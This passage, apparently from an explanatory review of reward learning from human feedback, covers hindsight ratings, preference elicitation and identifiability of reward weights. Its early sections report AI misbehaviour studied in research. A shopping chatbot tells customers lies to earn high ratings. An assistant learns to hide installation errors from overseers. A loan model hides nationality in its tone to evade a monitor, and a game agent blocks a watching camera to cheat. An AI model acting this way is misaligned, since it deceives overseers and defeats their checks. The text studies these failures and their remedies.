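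This is strong evidence that the timing of a question can matter, but the setting made hindsight unusually informative. Each customer had one requirement and could tell from the outcome whether the product met it. A designer could have caught the same lies by checking the chatbot's statements against the product list. There is no such list for advice about a career or a relationship, and simulating the outcome would mean inventing years of consequences. Non-buyers in the experiment also learned nothing new, so someone who had been talked out of a suitable television never found out.

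A larger Llama model, rather than people, provided the training feedback by playing the customer, the evaluator and the simulator. The results from human participants show that the finished chatbot served people better, but not that human overseers would have given equally useful feedback during training.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how people rate their everyday chatbot conversations in hindsight. Eight people installed a browser extension for two weeks. It prompted them to rate conversations about subjects such as homework, shopping and travel, and to rate them again when they opened an email that seemed related. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

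Trust changed in 40 of the 71 cases, falling in 32 and rising in 8 (p = 0.045). Relevance changed in 54 cases, but in both directions. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on a reply from ChatGPT, then learned from one of them that the employer had repealed it, which no overseer could have discovered by reading the reply more carefully.

The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. The researchers tested five kinds of rating, so a p-value of 0.045 for one of them could easily be due to chance. People who start with a high rating also have more room to go down than up. The related email showed only that the subject had come up again, not that the person had acted on the advice, and no comparison group gave a second rating without such a reminder. Still, a designer could copy the method with little effort by asking a sample of users two days later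 whether they would give the same rating.

### Predicting one's own satisfaction

Overseers can see what happened in a simulated outcome, but they still have to imagine how they would feel about it. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and others found that people are usually right about whether an event will please or upset them, but tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long. In one study, academics expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for years. Among those who had already been through one, the academics who got tenure and those who were denied it differed much less in happiness than the forecasts implied.

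This gives designers a reason to trust answers to "Which of these outcomes would you prefer?" more than answers to "How unhappy would this make you, out of ten?" An overseer can answer the first question by ranking two feelings, but the second requires predicting how strong a feeling will be, which people often overestimate. An overseer may correctly prefer an intact parcel to a broken one but greatly overestimate how long a customer will stay upset about the broken one. If the designer turns that estimate into a weight, the software may give far too much priority to preventing damage.

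People get used to bad outcomes, so ratings collected after they have lived with the results can mislead. A customer who rates a television a year later may no longer mind that it lacks 8K resolution, but the chatbot still lied and the customer still paid for something they hadn't wanted. Hindsight ratings depend on when the designer asks, and the latest rating isn't necessarily the right one. Recording the facts of the outcome separately helps preserve them when people's feelings change.

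### What the overseer cannot see

Even after the event, overseers may see only part of what happened. They may read a chatbot's summary of a website without opening the site, or see a program running without knowing which warnings the assistant switched off. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF teaches in such cases, assuming that overseers form a belief about the hidden part and judge by the reward they expect.

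One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10 points and a failed one −5. Overseers who see a log without errors believe there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, so they give a clean log 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 points. When an installation fails, they give the assistant −5 if it shows the error and 7 if it hides the error, although the installation is worth −5 either way, so training will teach the assistant to hide errors.

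Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the behaviour makes overseers overestimate the result. They also describe the opposite problem, overjustification, in which a system gives up some true value to prove that it did well. Suppose the installation worked, and the assistant can print a long log that proves it but wastes overseer time worth one point. The true value falls from 10 to 9, while the overseer's estimate rises from 7 to 9. Training will reward the long log even though the short one would be better for everyone.

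They proved that these two problems are hard to avoid. Suppose overseers' observations follow predictably from what happens, and training finds the behaviour that looks best to them. If that behaviour isn't actually the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes idealised overseers and unlimited data, so it doesn't show how often real systems will behave this way.

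The obvious remedy is to show overseers more and to use software to measure what they can't see, such as how hard the care robot pressed on a patient's arm. Designers could also model what overseers believe and correct for it, but this won't always be enough. Suppose overseers only ever see clean logs, and rate them at 7 points. With an 80% chance of success, that rating fits a success worth 10 and a hidden failure worth −5, but it also fits a success worth 9 and a hidden failure worth −1. Asking overseers directly about hidden failures might settle which is right, when more ratings of clean logs can't.

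Overseers can also misjudge things they can see directly if a system learns to argue persuasively. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave evaluators three minutes to check a model's answer to a question about a long text. After one form of RLHF, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%, although the model had barely improved at the task.

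Those figures are no longer good evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. In their post for the machine learning conference ICLR, they say they don't question the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. The shopping experiment independently supports that claim, because its chatbot won high ratings with false statements.

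### Approval before the outcome

Hindsight feedback can make matters worse when a system takes many steps. If overseers reward good results, training may find a plan that produces them in a way nobody understands or would have accepted. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking when the plan needs at least two steps that would not earn the reward separately.

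The researchers demonstrated it with invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version alone whether to approve the loan. They set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

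After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, but the monitor detected almost none of this. The model had learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should approve, more favourably than the identical finances of an English one. An overseer who saw only correct decisions and clean summaries would have had no reason to object.

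Farquhar and colleagues' remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). In ordinary training, a step earns credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. Under MONA, it earns only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which expresses how useful the overseer expects the step to be:

$$\text{credit for a step} = r^{\text{immediate}} + r^{\text{approval}}$$

The overseer considers what a step is likely to lead to, but training doesn't reward the step for what happens later. The model that rewrites an application gains nothing by improving its own later decision, so it has no incentive to hide the nationality in the rewritten text. With MONA, changing the nationality no longer affected the loan decisions, and the model's score fell to about the best possible from the other information.

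The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model complete each loan case and used its result as the approval. The hidden signals came back, because the frozen model also responded to the tone of the summary. They present this as a concrete way hindsight feedback can fail. It also shows a limit of the argument for simulated consequences. A shop simulator can ignore the chatbot's description of a television, but a simulator that finishes a long task has to start from the work the system has already done, and the system can put signals in that work.

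MONA and RLHS suit different failures. MONA can't stop a chatbot from writing a single flattering or false reply that an overseer likes, which is the problem RLHS tries to solve. Farquhar and colleagues would leave that problem to other ways of improving oversight, because they consider advance approval safer for future systems that far exceed human abilities. A designer today could reasonably use hindsight for one-off advice whose results are easy to check, and advance approval for the steps of a long task.

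Advance approval again requires overseers to predict outcomes. For the parcel service, answering "Should the software move tomorrow's deliveries to the northern depot?" requires knowledge of traffic, staffing and customers as well as values. Overseers can take their time, consult forecasts, or ask the system to explain itself, although explanations give the system another chance to persuade them. They will also reject some excellent plans because they don't understand them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a 2016 match first looked like a blunder to experts. In January 2025 they thought this drawback was too great for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first.

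Researchers have not yet shown that an imperfect approver can guide a system well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses one of the original MONA tests, a small game in which an agent should push one box into a hole while a camera watches. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. In the MONA team's released data, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. With MONA and a perfect approver, the agent never cheated and did the job properly 99.9% of the time.

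Heath then replaced the perfect approver with a model that had learned to approve from examples. In the best run the agent still never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps instead of about a million, so the agent may have avoided cheating because it had hardly learned to do anything. The learned approver also had an unrealistic advantage, because it was trained to predict cheating as well as proper behaviour. In practice, a designer can't provide labelled examples of a trick that nobody has recognised yet.

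## Computing a reward function from answers about outcomes, and checking it

Whichever questions overseers answer, someone has to turn the answers into numbers that software can use. For a reward function with three named weights, two answers and some school algebra can be enough. It is harder to check whether someone with quite different values could have given the same answers.

### Two answers and three weights

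Suppose an overseer of the delivery service considers a trip of 30 minutes for 4 euros exactly as good as one of 20 minutes for 6 euros, with the parcel intact both times. For two trips of equal length, the same overseer considers a damaged parcel delivered for 4 euros exactly as good as an intact one delivered for 10. Equally good trips must have equal rewards, so the weights on minutes, euros and damage have to satisfy

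$$30w_1 + 4w_2 = 20w_1 + 6w_2, \qquad 4w_2 + w_3 = 10w_2$$

The first equation simplifies to *w*₁ = 0.2*w*₂ and the second to *w*₃ = 6*w*₂. Together they determine the weights except for their overall size and sign. Setting the weight on cost to −1 per euro gives −0.2 per minute and −6 per damaged parcel, the weights used since the start. The weights +0.2, +1 and +6 also satisfy both equations, but software using them would choose slow, expensive trips that damage parcels. One more answer, that the cheaper of two otherwise identical trips is better, rules out these positive weights.

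The conditional means prior, described earlier as a way to turn a dispatcher's predictions into a model, does the same kind of algebra. Mikkola and colleagues write it as

$$b = X^{-1}g(m)$$

Here *m* lists the expert's average answers, each row of *X* describes one of the cases the analyst asked about, and *g* converts the answers to the scale on which the model adds its terms. In the dispatcher example, *g* leaves the delivery times unchanged.

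For choices, *m* can hold the probability that the overseer picks the first trip of each pair, each row of *X* the difference between the two trips, and *g* the conversion to log-odds that the Bradley–Terry formula implies. Indifference means a probability of 50%, or log-odds of 0. Suppose the overseer would also pick a trip of 40 minutes for 5 euros over one of 30 minutes for 8 euros 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. The three answers give

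$$\begin{pmatrix}10&-2&0\\0&-6&1\\10&-3&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_1\\w_2\\w_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The only solution is −0.2, −1 and −6. The third answer fixes both their size and their sign, which two indifferences could not do. But few people know that they would pick something 73% of the time, so a designer would have to offer the choice repeatedly and count the picks.

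### More answers than weights

With exactly as many answers as unknowns, every slip goes straight into the weights. Suppose the designer asks for three prices instead of one, and the overseer says that saving 10 minutes is worth 2 euros, saving 20 is worth 5, and saving 30 is also worth 5. No single price per minute fits. Least squares chooses the price that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

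$$\frac{10\times2 + 20\times5 + 30\times5}{10^2+20^2+30^2} = \frac{270}{1400} \approx 0.19 \text{ euros per minute}$$

Mikkola and colleagues give the least-squares formula for several weights, *b* = (*X*′*X*)⁻¹*X*′*y*, which Joseph Kadane and colleagues applied to experts' medians in 1980. In the delivery example, the answer about 30 minutes has nine times as much influence as the answer about 10, because least squares weights each answer's price per minute by the square of the minutes. A designer who thinks the overseer knows more about short delays should give the answers about them more influence. The fitted price is 1.14 euros below the overseer's answer for 20 minutes and 79 cents above it for 30. If further answers flatten out in the same way, the reward for saving time isn't a straight line, and no single weight on minutes will fit it well.

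When the answers are picks, designers usually fit the weights by maximum likelihood, the method already described for RLHF. Hartmann and colleagues do something similar for beliefs. Their expert divides the possible outcomes into *n* ranges and gives a probability for each, and they treat these probabilities as noisy readings of the model's own. The fit includes a number, α, that measures how closely the model can reproduce what the expert said:

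$$\hat\alpha \approx \frac{(n-1)/2}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose a dispatcher gives four ranges of delivery times probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. A model whose closest fit is 12%, 38%, 38% and 12% has an α of about 310, and one whose closest fit is 25% for each range has an α of about 7. A low α can mean that the model has the wrong shape or that the expert answered carelessly, so it gives a designer reason to investigate but doesn't identify the cause.

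### Cutting down the possible weights

Overseers who can't name an exact point of indifference can still pick the better of two trips. If one picks 20 minutes for 6 euros over 30 minutes for 4, then ten minutes must be worth more than 2 euros to them. Each possible set of three weights can be pictured as a point in a room. The sets that score the two trips equally form a flat sheet through the point where all the weights are zero, and the pick rules out everything on one side of it. The side that remains is a half-space:

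$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) \ge 0$$

Every further pick adds another sheet, and the weights that survive all of them form a wedge.

A designer can choose the questions so that the wedge shrinks quickly. Suppose only time and cost matter, and a minute is worth between zero and one euro. The table shows what happens if the designer always asks about the middle of the remaining range and a minute is actually worth 20 cents. The last column gives the chance that an overseer who follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the delivery weights answers correctly.

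| "Would you pay this to save ten minutes?" | Correct answer | Remaining range for one minute | Chance of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5.00 | No | 0 to 50 cents | 95% |
| €2.50 | No | 0 to 25 cents | 62% |
| €1.25 | Yes | 12.5 to 25 cents | 68% |
| €1.88 | Yes | 18.8 to 25 cents | 53% |
| €2.19 | No | 18.8 to 21.9 cents | 55% |

Two more correct answers would narrow the range to less than a cent. With several features, the remaining weights form a wedge instead of a line, and Shi and Knox use existing optimisation methods to find its middle. They invent the two trips to be compared so that each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining wedge, and they can round the numbers to make them readable. The number of questions grows as *O*(*n* log κ), where *n* is the number of features and κ = *nR*/ε compares the size *R* of the initial region with the error ε that the designer will tolerate.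 Roughly, twice as many features need a little over twice as many questions, while ten times the precision adds only a fixed number of questions per feature.

This guarantee assumes that every answer comes from one fixed set of weights. Each sheet passes through weights that are still possible, so some weights remain possible after either answer, and the answers never contradict each other. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage because the designer never asks the same question twice, but it also means that the method can't detect a mistake. If the overseer mistakenly says yes to 5 euros on the first question in the table, the range becomes 50 cents to a euro. Every later answer is then a truthful no, and this run of identical answers is the only warning. The designer ends up with a minute worth just over 50 cents, two and a half times the true value.

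Mistakes are also likely, because halving the range quickly leads to close calls, where people's choices are least stable. Based on the table's last column, an overseer would get all five answers right only about 12% of the time. A larger trade can reduce these mistakes. Saving 50 minutes for €10.94 tests the same price per minute as saving 10 for €2.19, but the gap between the options is five times as wide, which raises the chance of a correct answer from 55% to 72%. This helps only if the overseer values the fiftieth minute as much as the first. Shi and Knox leave the size of the trade to the designer.

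*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method designed to allow for noisy answers. The researchers generate many pairs of imagined outcomes and ask about the pair on which the surviving reward functions disagree most. When they assume the answers are noiseless, they find the surviving weights by linear programming, a standard way of solving many inequalities at once. For noisy answers, they fit a group of models by likelihood and look for pairs on which the models' predictions vary. In both cases, the two outcomes differ in at most two features, which the researchers expect to make them easier to compare.

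The tests used simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. In one test, a language model read a description of the aims and then judged pairs of imagined outcomes. On one insulin task, the resulting reward function scored 0.85 for agreement with the true one, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote a reward function directly from the same description. Judging pairs gave better results than writing the function directly on most tasks, but worse results on one of the traffic tasks. No people took part. The tests with simulated overseers used 1,000 or 2,000 comparisons, far more than most people would sit through. Nobody yet knows how well people can judge imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

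### Answers that fit more than one reward

Better questions can't identify the reward weights if the features always vary together in the trips that overseers see. Suppose every one of those trips costs 20 cents per minute. With weights of −0.2 per minute and −1 per euro, each minute lowers the score by 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A weight of −0.4 per minute and no weight on cost has the same effect. The two reward functions give every recorded trip the same score, so no number of comparisons between such trips can distinguish them.

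The two sets of weights disagree once the service gets a new option. Under the first set, a trip of 10 minutes for 10 euros scores −12 and one of 30 minutes for 4 euros scores −10, so the software chooses the slower, cheaper trip. Under the second, the scores are −4 and −12, so it chooses the faster one. Even weights that reward delay can fit. For example, +0.6 per minute of delay and −5 per euro also come to −0.4 per minute at the old prices.

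Fitting software will still return an answer. A common rule is to choose the weights that fit with the smallest sum of squares. Here that gives about −0.385 per minute and −0.077 per euro, so a minute is worth 5 euros instead of 20 cents. Nothing the overseers said supports the 5-euro figure, and it would change if the designer recorded time in hours.

Slight variation in prices isn't much better. Suppose an overseer can score trips in points and sees one that takes 10 minutes and costs €2, and another that takes 20 minutes and costs €4.10. The true scores are −4 and −8.1, which are enough to solve for both weights. If the overseer rounds the second score to −8, the calculated weight on cost is zero.

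Statisticians face the same difficulty when they work back from predictions to a prior. The analyst knows *p*(*y*), which is what the expert expects to observe, and the model *p*(*y*|θ), which gives the outcomes to expect if the parameters are θ. The unknown is the prior *p*(θ) in

$$p(y) = \int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

Mikkola and colleagues note that this is a well-known example of an ill-posed problem, in which very different solutions can fit almost the same data. Suppose single trips vary around their average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. One dispatcher thinks the average is 30 minutes, give or take 3. Another is sure it is either 27 or 33, depending on whether a bridge has reopened. For any range of times, their probabilities for a single trip differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and no one could report their beliefs that precisely. Analysts therefore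 add an assumption, such as that the prior is smooth or belongs to a family with few parameters. Like the rule about small weights, such an assumption can determine the result when the answers fit more than one solution.

### Which ambiguity matters

Designers don't need to know the exact reward function if every reward function that fits the answers leads to the same behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible when the designer has unlimited data of a given kind, and whether the differences between them matter for each use of the reward function.

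Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 points for entering the depot and a penalty of 3 points for leaving it. Without discounting (counting later rewards for less), a van that starts and ends its trip elsewhere gains nothing overall, so comparisons of whole trips can't reveal the change, and the best route stays the same. Researchers call such changes potential shaping.

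Perfectly consistent answers reveal less than noisy ones. If an overseer always picks the faster trip, the designer learns that 20 minutes is better than 30, and 30 better than 60, but may not learn by how much. The size of these differences matters when the software must choose between a road that always takes 30 minutes and one that takes 20 or 60 with equal chances. If the overseer errs more often on close calls, the errors show how close the options are. Skalse and colleagues proved that, with the right kind of noise and unlimited repetition, such errors can determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. They stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, which real overseers are unlikely to match. Asking directly about the gamble is safer, since their results show that preferences between gambles also reveal how much better one outcome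 is than another.

Ambiguity about a reward function can be harmless in one environment and harmful in another. Suppose a designer infers rewards only by watching drivers, and sees them take a shortcut that is clear half the time and jammed the other half. Rewards of +10 for clear and −10 for jammed have the same average as zero for both, so the drivers' behaviour fits either. In a city where the shortcut is clear nine times in ten, the averages are 8 and 0. Skalse and colleagues proved that many kinds of data leave the reward almost unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. Asking people to compare a clear shortcut with a jammed one would distinguish these rewards, so it helps to ask about outcomes as well as watch what people do.

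Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) state a general form of the 20-cent problem as a theorem in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. If the differences between possible trips in one environment don't cover every direction in which the weights can vary, even unlimited feedback there can't rule out some weights that feedback from another environment would. Similarly, for chatbots, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that comparisons between replies identify only the directions along which the compared replies differ. If the longer reply in every pair is also the more polite one, we can't tell from overseers' picks which quality they liked.

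The remedy is more varied cases rather than more answers. Larian and colleagues generated 50 small grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts, held out ten, and had a program choose the most informative worlds and questions from the other 40. In the simpler of two tests, rewards learned from the program's questions led to perfect behaviour in the held-out worlds, but rewards learned from the same number of random questions did not. When the questions asked for comparisons, the program used about six worlds and random choice used about seven, so the gain came from which cases the program chose, not how many. The program knew the true reward, which a designer doesn't, so the experiment shows the most that good selection could achieve.

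Random pairs did badly in the other test, where the agent had to avoid lava, because the two outcomes in a pair seldom differed in whether the agent touched it. Damaged parcels pose the same problem. If one trip in a hundred breaks something, only about 2% of random pairs contain one damaged and one intact parcel, so only about four of 200 comparisons help determine the weight for damage. A designer has to construct such pairs deliberately.

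### Options overlooked and differences missed

Inference also goes wrong if the designer misjudges which options the overseer considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers higher prices and fewer peanuts. In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. Inferring weights from a dispatcher's past bookings risks the same error, because the dispatcher may never have seen the cheaper courier. Showing an overseer two complete trips side by side largely avoids it.

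Even with both options on the screen, the overseer may miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\text{log-odds of picking } A = \eta + \beta\,\big(R(A) - R(B)\big)$$

Here β is how closely the overseer attends to the difference in value, and η is a habit, such as favouring the option on the left or the one in a familiar format. With no habit and full attention (β = 1), a gap of one point gives a 73% chance of picking the better option. A gap of four points gives the same chance if β is a quarter. The picks depend on the product of attention and the difference in value, so we can't work out either one separately from the picks. A similar problem arises in prior elicitation, where the dispatcher's range of delivery times could reflect doubt about the average, variation between trips, or both.

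A split vote can therefore mean that two outcomes are about equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to notice. Ordinary fitting treats both cases as a small difference in reward, though the second is more dangerous. Collecting more votes doesn't help much, since Xing shows that halving attention quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which option is better. Designers would do better to make the difference easier to see, for example by putting a photograph of the broken vase next to the price.

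### Four checks, in order

The designer can check fitted weights in four ways before anyone trains a system on them. The order of the checks matters because the first shows how well the weights could do on the second, and the last takes the most resources.

The designer can start by repeating some of the questions on another day, with the two options in swapped positions. The fitted weights predict how often the two answers should match. An overseer whose values never change will give the same answer twice only 61% of the time for trips one point apart, and 91% of the time for trips three points apart. If the answers match about this often, the overseer is behaving as the model assumes, and the designer needs more answers rather than different questions. Frequent changes between trips that are far apart in points suggest an unclear question, a careless overseer, or something that the overseer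 noticed on only one of the days. If the overseer keeps picking the option on the left, whichever trip is shown there, the overseer has a habit of the kind that Xing calls η.

The next step is to test the weights on comparisons that weren't used to fit them. If the weights predict the fitted answers well and the new ones badly, the model has too many weights for the amount of data. If they predict both badly even though the overseer answers repeated questions consistently, the reward function lacks a feature or has the wrong form. For instance, the overseer may care which customers have to wait, while the reward function includes only minutes, euros and damage. Twenty new comparisons are too few, because an observed success rate of 80% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. With a hundred comparisons, the standard error would be 4 points.

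Comparisons set aside at random share the gaps of the data they came from. If every trip cost 20 cents per minute, weights of −0.4 and 0 would pass this test as easily as the correct ones. Some of the new pairs should therefore be unlike anything in the records. The rule that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use to choose questions also works here, since a pair on which the surviving reward functions disagree, such as 10 minutes for 10 euros against 30 minutes for 4 euros, tests them in a way the earlier comparisons did not.

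The next step is to look for contradictions, first among the answers and then between the weights and the overseer's firm convictions. If the answers should be noiseless, linear programming can check whether any weights satisfy them all. If the answers are noisy but one reward function explains them all, the log-odds of picking A over B and B over C add up to the log-odds of picking A over C, as Xing proves in general. Suppose overseers pick A over B 55% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 55% of the time. The first two log-odds, 0.2 and 2.2, add up to 2.4, but the third is 0.2, so no single reward function explains these answers. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit will still rank B first, even though overseers picked A over B more often than not.

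If a mismatch like this is larger than chance would produce, no single reward function fits. Xing found such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. One possible cause is uneven attention. Another is that the votes came from many people, who asked different things and may have different preferences. A designer can separate these explanations by testing whether the mismatch persists within one person's answers.

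The designer can more easily find where the weights contradict an overseer's firm convictions by working out which trade-offs the weights allow. The delivery weights give −10 to a trip that takes 10 minutes, costs 2 euros and damages a parcel, and −11 to one that takes 40 minutes, costs 3 euros and leaves the parcel intact, so the software would choose the damaged parcel. An overseer who objects may only be making a close call, since the formula gives a 27% chance that they pick the intact parcel anyway. The designer should therefore ask again with the longer trip at 60 minutes, which widens the gap to five points and makes an accidental objection very unlikely. If the overseer still chooses the intact parcel, and the other weights are right, the penalty for damage must be more than 11 points instead of 6. The original answer could have been a slip, or the difference could reflect the tendency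 described earlier for people to give more weight to the most important feature when choosing than when naming a price. If the overseer rejects the damaged parcel however long the other trip takes, they are expressing a rule, and the designer should record it as a rule.

The last step is to train the system and show the overseer what it does. Statisticians have a similar step, in which they show the expert the fitted distribution and let them revise their answers. The overseer should see both ordinary trips and the highest-scoring ones. If the reward function gives no weight to cost, the software might send a 60-euro courier to save one minute, and an overseer would notice this on the first invoice.

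If the overseer dislikes a trip, the designer can ask which available alternative would have been better and calculate the reward for both. If the alternative scores higher, the reward function ranks the two trips as the overseer does, and training failed to find the better behaviour. If it scores lower, the reward function is wrong, and the designer can add the overseer's comparison to the data for the next fit. The designer should then repeat the earlier checks, because changing a weight to correct one comparison can change the ranking of many other trips.

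## When to ask for weights, reasons or scoring criteria as well

A pick between two trips gives the designer at most one bit of information, like a yes-or-no answer, so fitting weights takes many picks. Muslimani and colleagues used 148 judgements for the lunar lander's eight weights. Picks also reveal little about rare events. If one trip in 10,000 injures a pedestrian, an overseer who reviews 1,000 trips has a 90% chance of seeing no injury at all. The same overseer could say in one sentence that injuries matter more than anything else on the list.

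A pick also doesn't show why the overseer made it. Suppose trip A takes 20 minutes, costs 10 euros and delivers the parcel intact, while trip B takes 30 minutes, costs 6 euros and damages it. An overseer with the delivery weights prefers A, which scores −14 to B's −18. An overseer who values a minute at 50 cents and doesn't care about damage also prefers A, with scores of −20 and −21. The designer could use more comparisons to tell the two overseers apart, or could ask them why they chose A.

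### Asking which feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, added a second question to each comparison, which was what feature was most responsible for the preference. They assume that people tend to name the feature that makes the largest difference to the reward. With the weights' minus signs removed, the chance of naming feature *f* is

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta |w_f| d_f}}{\sum_i e^{\beta |w_i| d_i}}$$

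Here *d* is how much the two options differ on a feature, and β is how reliably the person identifies the feature that matters most. For an overseer with the delivery weights, the differences between A and B are worth 2 points for time, 4 for cost and 6 for damage. If β is 1, this overseer names damage 87% of the time. The overseer who doesn't care about damage names it less than 1% of the time, so the designer can be nearly certain after one answer which of the two is responding. It is sensible that the formula treats a reason as evidence that may be wrong, because people can fluently explain choices they never made.

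Basu and her co-authors tested the method on ten students, who taught a simulated car how they wanted it to drive. Each student answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 that also asked which feature decided the choice. In ten new situations, the students preferred the driving learned with the extra question 74% of the time. But the extra question doubled the number of answers each student gave, so the test doesn't show that asking for a reason helps more than asking for another comparison.

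In a small pilot, asking people for a reason also seemed to make their picks more reliable. The estimated consistency of their picks rose from 1.6 to 5.65. For options one point apart, that would raise the chance of picking the better one from 83% to over 99%. But when the software was going to ask for a reason, it chose pairs that differed in only a few features. Such pairs are easier to compare, so the improvement may have come from the pairs rather than the question. Designers can use such pairs whether or not they ask for a reason. They should also let people answer "I don't know", which improved the learned weights in simulation.

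### Telling people what the software has not learned

A designer can also name the feature before people respond. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied this with a robot arm that learns to carry a mug from demonstrations in which a person moves the arm by hand. If people always keep the mug upright but pass a laptop at varying distances, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the mug to think about it. The demonstrations look the same in both cases, so the software looks for features that vary more than expected and asks about them.

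Twelve people took part in the experiment with a real robot arm. The researchers told them the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from the laptop and away from people. In each task, earlier demonstrations had taught one of these aims badly, and participants gave three more demonstrations. They did this under three conditions: with no guidance, after the arm showed how it would currently move, and with a message naming the badly taught aim. The researchers then refitted the reward function and scored the movements it favoured, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best movements available.

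The score rose by 0.021 when people were told the feature's name, but fell by 0.016 when they were shown the behaviour and by 0.018 when they were given no guidance. This is evidence against always preferring concrete outcomes. People who watched the arm make its mistake were often wrong about which feature was at fault, while those who were told the feature's name nearly always focused on it.

However, much of the gain came from how the software used the demonstrations. When a message named the laptop, the software learned mainly about the laptop from the new demonstrations and largely ignored other features. Without that adjustment, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others did. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183). The designer has good reason to make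 the adjustment when a message names the feature, because people then know what to demonstrate. But the study provides only weak evidence that naming the feature improved the demonstrations themselves.

A feature's name can also be ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about the laptop, some participants kept the mug as far from the laptop as possible. Others demonstrated a safe working distance and brought the mug closer than they had without the message. Five participants preferred hearing the feature's name, five preferred seeing the movement, and two preferred no guidance. A designer can provide both the name and the movement.

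*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, came close to that by replacing the extra demonstrations with comparisons between two simulated movements. The software kept what it had learned about the well-taught features and discarded its estimate for the badly taught one, so it chose pairs that differed mainly in that feature. In half the conditions, a message also told people which feature to focus on. Twelve people answered ten comparisons per task. Targeting the badly taught feature and naming it each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer.

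In simulation, though, naming only one feature stopped helping after a while, and sometimes the reward got worse. In the parcel service, this would happen because an overseer told to "concentrate on damage" picks the intact parcel every time, so the designer never learns from the answers how many minutes an intact parcel is worth. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. A designer could name the feature for the first few comparisons and then ask the overseer to consider everything.

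In both experiments, the researchers gave participants their aims and correctly told the software which feature was the problem. The results therefore show how well people communicate values they have just learned. If the software had identified the wrong feature, it would have directed people's attention to that feature instead of the real problem.

### Treating written weights as evidence

People who write weights usually have particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered. If the software takes the reward function literally, it treats lava as harmless because the function has no penalty for it.

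Their alternative is to treat the written weights as evidence about what the author wants. They assume that authors tend to write weights that produce good behaviour in the situations they are thinking of. The probability that the true weights are *w*, given the written weights *w̃*, is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where φ̃ is the features of the behaviour that the written weights produce in those situations, and β is how good the author is at writing weights. *P*(*w*) is how plausible *w* was beforehand. *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every set of weights the author could have written.

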